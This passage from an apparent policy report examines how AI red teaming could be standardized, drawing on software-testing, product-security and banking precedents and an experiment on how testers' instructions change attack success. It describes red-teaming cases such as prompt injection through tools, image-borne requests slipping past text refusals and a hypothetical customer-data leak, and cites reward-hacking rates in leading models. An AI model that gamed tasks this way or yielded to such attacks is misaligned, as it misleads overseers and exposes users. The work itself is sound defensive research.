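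ISO/IEC 29147 is about violations of a security policy, so a supplier's security desk might reasonably close a report that a system gives similar customers unequal answers, a harm that involves no security flaw. Existing categories can also distort findings that do involve security. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* argues that when a prompt injection passes through several tools, a category from an older list of software weaknesses would leave out how the system failed. HackerOne sells a service with its own categories, so it has a reason to find the old ones inadequate. A team could avoid the problem by using an existing category to make the finding searchable and adding a full description of the injection's path.

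Poor reporting channels also make it harder to know how common these problems are. OWASP ranked the risks by combining practitioners' votes, weighted at 75%, with data from 6,639 recorded incidents. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams defend against it so well that few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but it may also be that some victims never notice the attack, others have nowhere suitable to report it, or practitioners overrate the risk. The existing records don't show which explanation matters most.

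### The case for more accountability

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming lacks the mutual accountability customary in security work. They say leading AI companies' usage policies often don't protect people who test in good faith, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach of contract. They also say researchers often skip responsible disclosure. Critics complain that jailbreak researchers don't check whether an attacker could have found the same content with a web search.

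One proposal assigns matching duties to the organization that owns the system (the host) and the red team. The host states what it wants from the exercise, gives reasonable legal protection and allows publication after a grace period. The red team stays within the agreed limits and reports flaws under the host's disclosure policy. The two decide in advance who will notify other affected companies. If the host does this, it keeps the red team informed, and the red team should consider following up if it hears nothing.

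The grace period is probably the most valuable of these duties, since it limits how long a host can keep a finding quiet. It is less realistic for the insurer, which would be very unlikely to let a contractor publish details of its security. For commercial work, the contract could instead allow the testers to notify the supplier of a faulty component if the insurer has not done so within, say, 30 days.

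The evidence for the gap is stronger for academic research than for paid work, because the literature review behind the argument covered published papers and a researcher who attacks a public chatbot has no host to make agreements with. Several of the paper's authors work at the institute that runs the CERT Coordination Center, so they know disclosure well but may be inclined to favour existing institutions.

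Two proposals led by Shayne Longpre address the gap. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, provided that the researchers follow the company's disclosure rules. Even without a threat to sue, a suspension can cut off a researcher's access in the middle of a study. Companies may object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and that companies could judge them by their conduct. One company's promise still wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

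*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) goes further, calling for standard AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre that passes reports to every developer that may be affected. Under such a programme, the insurer could report both the letter and the unequal answers. Sinha and colleagues oppose a separate centre for AI because attackers don't distinguish between software and models. A shared reporting form would partly address both concerns. A coordinator could send F-05 to security staff at several companies and the unequal answers to people who understand discrimination.

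### What to publish when the methods are secret

Security researchers have a good argument for openness. Sinha and colleagues point out that many attack tools are freely available, and they think these tools help defenders more than attackers because defenders can find and patch flaws before release. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for AI, since many AI flaws have no patch. Publishing the insurer's letter would help attackers immediately, while the supplier might need months to make its model resist the letter.

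Secrecy has a cost as well. If only the company and its testers see a report, nobody else can discover that the team spent two days on the work or ignored half the product. The full report has to stay confidential, as the testers' records do, but most of the ten items in the first table contain no attacks. The insurer could publish a summary like this:

> Three people hired by our risk department attacked release 3.2 of our assistant for 260 hours in November. They did not test the payment system or the staff intranet. They found seven flaws and rated two as high. We have repaired and retested five. We have contained a sixth, which comes from a model we rent, and reported it to the supplier. The seventh remains open, so customers may still receive unclear answers about joint policies. The team tested invented policies, so older scanned documents may cause problems it did not see.

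A reader can't check this summary, but the insurer could let its regulator or an auditor read the full report under a duty of confidence and publish the auditor's opinion. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full report. If the insurer later released the report, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the report. The insurer could release the prompts once they no longer worked.

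Some subjects need more caution. For example, a summary would help a poisoner if it named the step in making a toxin that a model gives good advice about. For such subjects, the developer should publish only the broad category, the testers' qualifications and whether the safeguards held, and give the rest to a government institute with the expertise to check it.

Outside testers already publish some results. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of risks in leading models, with 17 benchmarks. It argued that much of the data from developers' own tests remains private. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, controls what it publishes, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and lets others reuse the results. These are good safeguards, and it needs them because it also tests models privately for AI companies.

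According to the announcement, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it), ranging from 0.7% to 9.5%. Figures like these can't replace a red team's report because they don't show what a tester tried after an unexpected reply.

The same ten items are useful for reading a developer's system card. The model version is a good item to check first, because a red team working before release may attack an earlier version than customers receive. If the card gives a success rate but no hours, exclusions or failed attempts, readers learn something about the model but very little about how the red team searched for failures.

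## How other fields wrote standards for exploratory testing

Software testers, product security evaluators and financial regulators have all written rules for testers who improvise. The rules most useful for AI red teaming let testers choose their attacks but specify a tester's mission and time, the strength of the attacker a product has to resist, or the people and phases in a test. Software testing had the worst dispute over its rules, and the same dispute could easily recur in AI red teaming because ISO/IEC plans to align TS 42119-7 with the series of standards that software testers disputed.

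### The petition against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

By the summer of 2014, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE had published three of a planned five standards on software testing. That August a tester named James Christie attacked the series at a testing conference, and the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to stop it. Many of the opponents belonged to the context-driven school, which holds that the value of any testing practice depends on the project.

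Christie's main objection, quoted in InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014), was that the series demanded heavy documentation in advance, which distracted testers from useful preparation. He expected the series to do its damage through contracts. If buyers and their lawyers insisted on compliance, companies that would otherwise have ignored the series would have to follow it to win work.

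Cem Kaner, a testing professor who also trained as a lawyer, worried about how courts would use ISO 29119. Suppose a consultant advises a client on testing, the client releases bad software, and its customers lose money and sue. As Kaner explained in *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, the court may have to decide whether the advice met the ordinary standard of the profession. A comprehensive ISO standard would be compelling evidence of what that standard is. The consultant might have had good reasons to work differently, but she would struggle to convince a jury that ISO was wrong. Kaner based this prediction on the general rules on negligence, which he noted vary between countries.

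Other objections concerned who had written the series. In *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, James Bach (2014) recalled a management class in which his group declared consensus over his objections, in effect by no longer counting him as a member. He thought ISO had done the same to context-driven testers. Michael Bolton, another opponent, looked up where the working group's members worked. He concluded on his blog, DevelopSense, that six of the nine core members had ties to consultancies, some of which sold help with the new standard. Bolton was not neutral, since he sold training in a rival approach, but anyone could check the affiliations he listed.

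Most people, including those who signed the petition, didn't know what the documents said, according to TechWell's *ISO 29119* (2014). This was partly the publishers' fault, because each document had a suggested price of $200. A trade magazine criticized the petition more harshly, under the headline *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (Professional Tester, 2014).

### What the authors replied

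Stuart Reid, who led the working group, answered the petition on 8 September 2014. He denied that big business had driven the work and listed the seven editors' employers, which included a government department, a charity and a university. He also denied any link with ISTQB, an organization that certifies testers. But Bolton's readers pointed out that one of the editors had written that the series was based on ISTQB's syllabuses.

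In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, a member of the British panel that follows the working group suggested that the petitioners take their complaints to their national standards bodies. That is the correct route under ISO's rules, but it does little to reassure people who believe the committee has already decided it needs a standard of this kind. Christie argued that a committee can't show consensus by polling only those who agree with the project.

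The most substantial reply was in the series itself, which doesn't require every organization to follow every provision. Reid (2013) had explained in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, a set of slides from the year before the petition, that standards are not compulsory unless someone mandates them. He also distinguished full conformance from tailored conformance, in which an organization selects or changes the provisions it will follow and declares what it has done. According to the University of Edinburgh's teaching slides, *ISO 29119-3*, Part 3 of the series illustrates both with a traditional company that conforms fully and a company using agile methods that decides what to include according to risk.

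ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering*, Part 2 (final draft of the second edition, 2021), offers a third option. An organization can claim full conformance to *tasks* by carrying out every required activity in the processes it has chosen, or full conformance to *outcomes* by achieving the required results with any method. If it chooses outcomes, the provisions on activities become guidance, even those worded with "shall".

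These options address much of Christie's complaint about paperwork, but not his complaint about contracts, because a buyer who doesn't understand testing may write "full conformance" into the tender. The 2021 draft explains how an organization can require its suppliers to follow a minimum set of processes as a condition of trade.

The draft also acknowledges that an organization doing both scripted and exploratory testing may find it hard to meet every test design requirement in its exploratory testing. It can either claim full conformance for the scripted tests and let testers do additional informal ones, or claim tailored conformance.

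For AI red teaming, this solution would be nearly useless. The insurer could claim full conformance for the stock jailbreaks it sent with a tool, but the conversation in which a tester noticed the wrong excess would be an informal extra outside the claim. A buyer reading the claim would learn about the least informative part of the exercise. Conformance to outcomes looks more promising. TS 42119-7 could require that the team has investigated every high-risk scenario and can explain why it stopped, while letting each team choose its method. The drafters would have to word the outcomes so that an assessor could verify them.

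### What became of the dispute

The series continued despite the petition. BCS (2018), the British computing society whose members led the work, reported to its testing group that all five parts were out by September 2018. The committee approved further parts that year, including one on agile projects and one on AI-based systems, according to *About ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119*. The second edition of Part 1 appeared in January 2022 and remains an active standard, according to IEEE (2022).

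The opponents also had a more modest aim, which they achieved. An FAQ on DevelopSense explained that they wanted to put their disagreement on record so that a lawyer or auditor couldn't present the series as the view of the whole profession. It is harder to establish whether buyers went on to demand conformance, as Christie feared, because most testing contracts are private.

The committee did act on some complaints. Users of the first edition struggled with the idea of "test conditions", the testable features from which they were supposed to derive tests, so the second edition replaced it with "test models". That took eight years, from 2013 to 2021. AI attacks go out of date much faster, so TS 42119-7 shouldn't contain anything about particular attacks that would become harmful if it stayed in force for eight years.

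The objection about who writes the standard applies to AI too. Firms that sell red teaming have useful experience, but they also have an interest in making their own method the official one. ISO/IEC could reduce suspicion by publishing the drafters' employers and consulting practitioners who doubt that the work can be standardized. Those practitioners might still accept some standards. Bolton wrote on DevelopSense that he accepted standards where physical things or communication systems have to work together, but objected to standardizing the testing itself. A common format for reporting a flaw to several companies is arguably the kind of standard he accepted.

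### A mission, ninety minutes and a debrief

Exploratory testers had already found a way to account for their work. *Session-Based Test Management* (Jonathan Bach, 2000) describes how Bach and his brother James led a team that tested a large product at short notice without predefined procedures. Bach found it hard to keep track of the testers' work, because some gave detailed notes at the end of the day while others said little more than that they had done some testing.

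The brothers divided the work into sessions. Each session had a charter that briefly stated what to test or which problems to look for. Sessions typically lasted about 90 minutes, though short ones took about 45 minutes and long ones about two hours. During a session, the tester did not deal with email, meetings or phone calls. She wrote a session sheet with the charter, the start time, the files used, free-form notes, and any bugs or open questions. She also estimated how she had divided her time between testing, investigating bugs and setting up.

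The manager then debriefed the tester on what happened, what she achieved, what got in her way, what remained to be done and how she felt about it. He could use the debrief to question her, coach her and decide whether to accept the report.

Nobody wrote test cases in advance, and even the charter wasn't binding. A tester who came across something important could follow it, and recorded the work as "opportunity" testing. If she spent almost the whole session on opportunity testing, the manager rewrote the charter to match what she had done and saved the original for another session. If she couldn't make progress, she was to abandon the session and start a different one.

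In the article's example, a tester explores the View menu of a mapping program. He finds that zooming in makes the program prompt for a second CD that is already in the drive. He also records that he doesn't know which details should appear at each zoom level. The second note is valuable because the manager learns from it that the team lacks an oracle for some results.

The managers had assumed that each tester would complete about three sessions a day, but the records showed an average of about two over two months. Testers spent 61% of their time outside sessions. If the same were true of the insurer's 260 hours of manual work, only about 100 would have gone into attacking the assistant or investigating what turned up. A client should therefore ask whether the hours in a red team's report are session hours or working hours.

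Jonathan Bach acknowledged that a smooth-talking tester could use the sheets and debriefs to mislead the manager about the work. He also reported that when the team tried dropping the debriefs, the sheets became poor and the figures meaningless. Even with debriefs, the figures were rough. The three shares of the tester's time on the article's own sample sheet add up to 110%, although the team's software ran about 80 checks on each sheet. A colleague warned that senior testers would resent the paperwork, and Bach conceded that good testing doesn't strictly need this much structure. His article describes one team's experience and doesn't include a comparison that would show whether sessions helped the team find more bugs.

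Of the three precedents, this one needs the least change for AI. The insurer's charter might be:

> Find out whether an ordinary customer can learn anything about another customer's policy. Start with questions about joint policies. Do not use known jailbreaks in this session.

This charter specifies a harm and where to look for it, so it doesn't go out of date when a developer trains the model to resist last year's prompts. Session sheets are also easier to verify than they were in 2000. A chatbot works in text, so the team can attach the complete conversation for the manager to compare with the tester's account.

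The method doesn't deal with varying outputs, because a failure in ordinary software, such as a map program mishandling a CD, will usually happen again. Someone testing an AI system can see a failure once and then be unable to reproduce it for an hour. The team should give promising failures a separate session for repeat tests, so that the repeats don't use up the time for exploring. A session that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software, since the same questions might have produced a leak on another day.

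The debrief could help with disputed judgments. A tester who thinks a reply about flood cover is misleading could show it to an insurance specialist the same afternoon, while she still remembers what she was trying to do. A standard could require a charter, a time limit, a sheet and a debrief for every session. An assessor could check that all four exist, but would still have to read some of the sheets to judge whether the testers were paying attention.

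### Rating the attacker instead of listing attacks

Evaluators using the Common Criteria, the ISO/IEC 15408 standards for product security, have to decide whether a product is secure enough, because almost any device will fail if an attacker has unlimited time and money. They estimate an attack's "attack potential", the effort somebody would need to find the flaw and exploit it. Their manual, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, has a table of points for making this estimate.

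Suppose an evaluator finds a way to read the encryption key from the memory of an office router. The attack takes an expert three weeks and requires several days alone with the router, specialized electronics, and design information that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

| Factor | Points in version 3.1 of the manual | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 |
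| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 3 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** |

The evaluator looks up the total in a second table. If the easiest successful attack needs 10 to 13 points, the product resists attackers with "basic" potential. At 14 to 19 points it resists "enhanced-basic" attackers, at 20 to 24 "moderate" ones, and at 25 or more "high" ones. Below 10 points it gets no rating. The router's 21 points put it in the "moderate" band, unless the evaluator finds an easier attack.

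This fixes the strength of the attacker without prescribing an attack. The manufacturer claims a level of resistance, and the evaluator may use any method to show that someone at or below that level can break in. The evaluator can score new techniques with the same five factors, so nobody has to revise the standard to cover them.

The scale still left evaluators a lot of room for judgment. One might call a skilled student "proficient" and another an "expert", which changes the total by three points and could move the product into another band. European smart card evaluators responded by writing a version of the table for their own products, along with a confidential catalogue of attack methods that they keep up to date. They found the shared catalogue useful even though they already had the points scale, but they kept it out of the standard.

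Governments moved towards fixed tests for many ordinary products. Under a 2014 agreement, countries generally recognize each other's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless the evaluation follows an agreed profile for that type of product. The profile specifies the product's security requirements and how to test them. The countries wanted evaluations to be comparable, reproducible and affordable, so they gave evaluators less freedom. TS 42119-7 may come under the same pressure towards fixed tests if buyers start comparing red team results.

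It is also unclear how much safer the evaluations made products. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American scheme lacked performance measures and had difficulty documenting its effectiveness.

The insurer's leak shows how the points would work for AI. The exercise began on 2 November and the tester noticed the wrong excess on 11 November, so the time scores 2. She needed no special expertise, inside knowledge or equipment, and any customer can use the chat, so the other factors score 0. The total of 2 is far below the first band. This score describes the flaw clearly and fairly, and the directors would learn more from it than from the number of jailbreaks the assistant resisted.

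The scale does not account for how often an attack works. If an attack succeeds once in 50 tries, and each try is independent, about 150 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. At one try a minute, this takes two and a half hours, which still scores 0 for time, so the scale would treat this attack the same as one that works every time. A red team would therefore have to report the success rate alongside the points.

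Ratings for AI would also go out of date quickly. If somebody published the router's design and a guide to the attack, a proficient person might repeat it within a week, and the total would fall from 21 to 12 even though the router hadn't changed. A jailbreak can lose its points overnight, because anyone can copy a prompt and most people already have the equipment. An AI rating should therefore include a date and state whether it covers finding the attack or only repeating it.

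Attack potential points don't help when people disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Evaluators can tell whether they have obtained the router's key. But a team testing for unequal answers to similar customers would need to define unfair treatment before it could estimate the effort needed to produce it. Attack potential therefore suits leaks, unauthorized actions and help with clearly dangerous tasks much better than bias or bad advice.

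### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators took a different approach because they also want to test a bank's own defenders. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 for important financial firms in the UK. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made threat-led penetration testing compulsory for financial firms selected by the authorities. A 2025 Commission regulation (2025/1190) sets out the details.

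All three schemes separate the roles. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how. The red team carries out the attack, and test managers from the authority follow the whole test. CBEST has four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. TIBER-EU and DORA group much the same work into preparation, testing and closure.

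| Subject | What the EU rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Live systems that support several or all critical or important functions | Which functions to include, if the authority agrees |
| Threat intelligence | An outside provider proposes scenarios, and the bank selects at least three | Which attackers to imitate |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks of active testing | The route, tools and timing |
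| External testers | A manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each | The mix of skills beyond that |
| Closure | Reports from both sides, a joint replay of the attack and a plan for repairs | Which repairs to make |

A scenario might have the red team imitate a criminal group that wants to send fraudulent payments. The testers may start with a fake email and, if that fails, try to get in through a badly protected supplier. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that they don't spend the rest of the 12 weeks trying to get in. The report records this help because a bank that testers entered only after a leg-up was harder to break into than one they entered without it.

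Under DORA, the authority attests that the bank's test followed the rules, and doesn't pass or fail the bank. Authorities in other member states recognize the attestation, so a bank that operates in five countries needn't repeat the test in each. Attesting only to how the bank ran the test also avoids a problem in conformity assessment, because the authority doesn't have to certify that the testers found everything.

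*Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, provides some evidence of how such schemes work in practice. Its researchers approached 294 organizations and interviewed 18, mostly red teaming companies and in-house teams. The interviewees said clients buy red teaming mainly to comply with regulations, and cited CBEST as an example of strict British rules. They thought such rules had improved defences and discouraged unethical practices, such as targeting individual employees too aggressively. They also saw compulsory testing spreading from banks to telecommunications and national infrastructure.

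Some interviewees feared that overly strict regulation would produce standardized frameworks, push prices down and reduce testers' creativity. Others partly blamed staff shortages on certificates that expire after two or three years, because many professionals don't want to keep retaking the exams. Interviewees also said that clients often can't tell good providers from bad ones and choose cheaper firms over more competent ones. Some companies reportedly win red team contracts without having the necessary skills, then subcontract the work to specialists.

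These are opinions from a small group, most of whom sell red teaming and would dislike falling prices. DSIT didn't compare regulated tests with unregulated ones. The worry about routine is still credible, because a client who buys a test only to satisfy a regulator has little reason to pay for the most inventive team. The interviewees said a large, complex red team exercise is expensive, and they saw a growing divide between organizations that regulation requires to buy one and those that can't or won't pay.

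The Bank of England also publishes summaries of the weaknesses that CBEST tests find, which have repeatedly included basic problems such as weak passwords, slow patching and excessive access rights. This suggests that the tests produce real and useful findings and that many banks haven't learned from them, though the summaries can't show what the testers missed.

### What AI could take from the banks

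The separation of roles would work well for AI red teaming. The insurer could have a control team in its risk department, keep the exercise secret from the staff who watch for alarms, and replay each successful attack with them afterwards. An authority's attestation would suit AI developers who sell in many countries, though somebody would have to pay for test managers who understand the models.

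Threat intelligence would transfer less well. It helps banks because criminals have attacked them for decades and left records. There are far fewer records of attacks on AI products, and no intelligence report would have predicted the insurer's leak, because it did not require an attacker. Cyber red teams, as Sinha and colleagues point out, are also mainly concerned with harm to organizations, such as financial loss, whereas AI can also harm its users or society. A scenario built around a criminal group would not lead testers to a lonely customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot. An AI scheme could keep the outside provider but ask it to study users and past failures as well as attackers.

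The experience requirements would be hard to meet in a field as young as AI red teaming. The EU rules allow exceptions if the bank reduces the resulting risks. An AI scheme could count experience in security or the product's field, and require at least one tester to show skill with AI in a practical trial.

DORA generally requires a test every three years, though the authority can change the interval. An AI product may change several times a year, and a full 12-week exercise after each change would be too expensive for the insurer. The insurer could run the full exercise at launch and after major changes, and use a few 90-minute sessions after smaller ones.

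## What fixed instructions and test lists do to AI red teaming

The wording of a red team's instructions affects how often its attacks succeed, though the experimental evidence comes from software agents, not people. Fixed test lists work well for known flaws but don't help testers find flaws that nobody has listed. The drafts of Part 8 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series and NIST's AI 200-2 are meant to avoid being checklists by leaving the choice of tests to whoever runs the exercise, but a weak team could still satisfy either document.

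### Instructions in 228 exercises and methods

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual red teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. They found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, how precisely they named a harm, and whether they contained examples.

Instructions and time limits varied widely between exercises. The organizers of one exercise told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others gave testers a named area of risk and a list of its subcategories. Some organizers never explained what would count as a harmful reply. Testers had anything from 30 minutes to two weeks. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same class of harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common.

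Some developers report that they did red teaming but don't describe the testers' instructions, so readers can't tell which harms the testers were told to look for.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

To test whether these differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took five texts that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute had used with human testers. They had a language model rewrite each text to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy.

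The model also wrote each version at three levels of detail. The least detailed instructions named only the kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle level named a narrower category, such as loss of life, and the most detailed named a specific case, such as directions for making a particular poison. Five texts, three harms and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions.

The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the red teamer, writing 100 attack prompts for each set and improving them with an existing automated method. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks against five models with publicly available weights and got 20,812 usable replies. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

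| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named as a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Harm named as a specific case | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium-length text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

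Attacks succeeded more often with examples and less often with definitions, although both make an abstract harm more concrete. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may lead to prompts that the target refuses.

The effect of more specific instructions differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific, and for autonomy it fell from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% for a specific case. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, naming a narrower and more serious physical harm cut the rate from about 14% to 5%. A committee therefore can't assume that more detailed instructions will make a red-teaming exercise either stronger or weaker.

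Feffer and colleagues conclude that what a team is instructed to look for matters nearly as much as which model it tests. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. If the success rate starts at 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

Some harms may be easier to elicit however well someone words the instructions, so part of the 1.24 may reflect differences in the task rather than in how it was described. The instructions clearly had an effect, but their four properties explain only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the kind of harm, the original text and the target model raises this to about 10%.

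The results for examples and definitions are the least certain. Both features came with the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the texts with definitions may have been less effective for some other reason. The finding about length has a similar weakness because it depends on 45 texts, no matter how many attacks the agent made with each. The ranking of short and long texts also reverses once the analysis accounts for the other factors.

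### How far the agents stand in for people

The experiment had no human participants. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with people, and they hope theirs will lead to such research. They repeated the experiment with a more capable commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target, and found the same main patterns. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small model, but the repeat doesn't show that people would respond the same way.

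Fixed instructions and test lists are likely to affect how people test. Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a problem can change people's decisions. Feffer and colleagues review research suggesting that telling people to be creative can help them produce ideas, depending on the rest of the instructions. Among the Chinese practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed, testers who had lists of sensitive keywords hardly looked beyond them.

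People can also depart from their instructions in ways the agent couldn't. The agent was told to follow its instructions "carefully" and produce prompts in batches of 20. It could revise a prompt that had failed, but only to pursue the harm it had started with. The insurer's tester planned to defeat the input filter but dropped that plan when she noticed an excess of £350. An experienced tester may also recognize that an instruction is too narrow and argue with whoever wrote it.

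The study also doesn't address the question that matters most for a standard, which is whether checklists lead testers to overlook whole kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues measured only how often attacks succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 22% of its attempts could find the same flaw every time, while one that succeeds in 15% could find six different flaws. Feffer and colleagues are surely right to argue that a team can't certify the absence of harms it never looked for, but this follows from logic rather than from their success rates.

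Their practical advice is sound even if the effects on people turn out to be smaller. They want teams to publish their instructions, or to describe them using the 13 dimensions if publishing them would help attackers. The insurer could do this by attaching the testers' charters to its confidential report and adding a sentence to the public summary about what the testers were told to look for.

### What Microsoft's red team learned

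By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that testing so many products entirely by hand had become impractical, so the team built a free tool called PyRIT. They credit it with helping testers find important vulnerabilities faster and cover more risks. They say the tool adds to human judgement and creativity, and one of their eight lessons is that the human element is "crucial".

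A fixed test list can both waste time and miss flaws. A small model may not understand a request written in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably achieve nothing. A tester who knows this can skip those attacks unless a standard list requires them. In one operation, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when they arrived in an image. A team that had only a list of text prompts would have reported that the model behaved well.

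The team also looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet. As models became more persuasive, its members considered how a scammer might use one and built a working demonstration of an automated scam conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't be relied on for such cases because they measure harms people already recognize.

For each operation, however, the team uses the same headings to describe the system, the person it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The person imitated may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. The headings make very different attacks easier to compare and leave testers free to choose what to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it, much as the Japan AI Safety Institute does.

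This is a developer's account of its own work, and Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the cases. They don't report how many flaws people found without the tool, or how many the tool found without people. The team had tested products only up to 2024, and automated attackers have improved since. Their experience is good evidence that a large team needs automation, but weaker evidence about how much of the work will still need people.

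### Fixed tests against tests that change

In one of the three applications in NIST's ARIA pilot, fixed prompts exposed much more risk than human red teamers did. The pilot can't show which approach is better, but this result is a good reason for a standard to keep fixed tests alongside exploration.

In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Infosys researchers Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) report that ASTRAL, a tool that generates new tests automatically, exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets did. The advantage came from new tests rather than human insight, so a standard could capture some of it by requiring fresh prompts, without requiring skilled testers.

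Fixed lists can also make a defence look better than it is. Another study in the review found that filters' performance varied drastically with the style of jailbreak. When attacks differed from those in the familiar data, simple filters sometimes matched or beat the most advanced ones. A company that chose its filter by its score on one well-known list could therefore buy a more expensive filter that protects it less well.

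### The case for writing things down

Unguided red teaming also has faults. Srivastava and colleagues note that manual testing can be inconsistent, can miss some kinds of attack, and costs too much to repeat often. They consider standardized datasets central to research because these make assessments systematic, reproducible and comparable. Newer datasets, they add, include details that make results easier to trace. They are mainly interested in automation, so they may tend to stress what people do badly, but their complaint about consistency is hard to dismiss.

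Suppose the insurer had told its testers only to find problems with the assistant. They are security specialists, so they spend three weeks looking for leaks and never check whether customers with similar policies get unequal answers. Their report lists seven leaks, and the directors cannot tell from it that the team never tested for an entire kind of harm. If the insurer had given the team a written list of concerns that included unequal answers, they would have had to write something next to that item, even if only "not tested".

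Outside evaluators would benefit from common rules too. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these evaluators have no uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest and a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. An evaluator who wants a week with the full product is in a stronger position if a standard requires it.

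A standard could require evaluators to describe the settings of their tests, but it couldn't make the results apply more widely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

Some of the demand for detail comes from industry. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, stressed the importance of separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. A committee that keeps its standard entirely general to protect testers' freedom may therefore disappoint some of the companies it hopes will use it.

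### Part 8: objectives without a number of prompts

ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 8 would state objectives without setting a minimum number of prompts, which it calls a "qualitative, objective-driven specification". It mentions false statements, toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data as risks of text-to-text systems. The working group may have changed this approach since.

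A minimum number of prompts would be easy to check but also easy to abuse. If the standard required 1,000 prompts on disclosure, a firm could write one question and have a program rephrase it 999 times. A team that found the insurer's leak with its twelfth question about joint policies would still have to send 988 more prompts instead of spending that time understanding the leak.

If the standard doesn't set a number of tests, its objective has to be more detailed. Suppose it requires a team to assess whether the assistant discloses sensitive data. A weak firm could ask the assistant for other customers' passwords 20 times, receive 20 refusals and report that it had met the objective. The proposal says it is important that risks are "adequately assessed", but an assessor couldn't verify that without more detail.

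The committee could require specific tests, such as tests with customers who have similar names. That requirement would have caught the insurer's leak. But it would also encourage the next team to test similar names, record a pass and stop, even though the next product might instead confuse two customers at the same address.

A workable compromise would be to specify the harm and the people it could affect, and require each team to explain its choice of tests and its reasons for stopping. For example:

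> For each concern, the team *shall* record the ways the harm could reach a user, which of them it tested, and why it stopped searching.

The weak firm would have to write that it considered only direct requests for passwords, which a buyer could recognize as inadequate. A stronger team would have no list of attacks to stop at, because the clause doesn't give one. But a good writer could still make a poor search sound reasonable, so the assessor would need to read some of the conversations as well as the explanation. Session charters and ratings of attack potential also have the advantage of setting limits without listing attacks, and they also need a capable reader.

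### NIST AI 200-2: standardizing how to design a test

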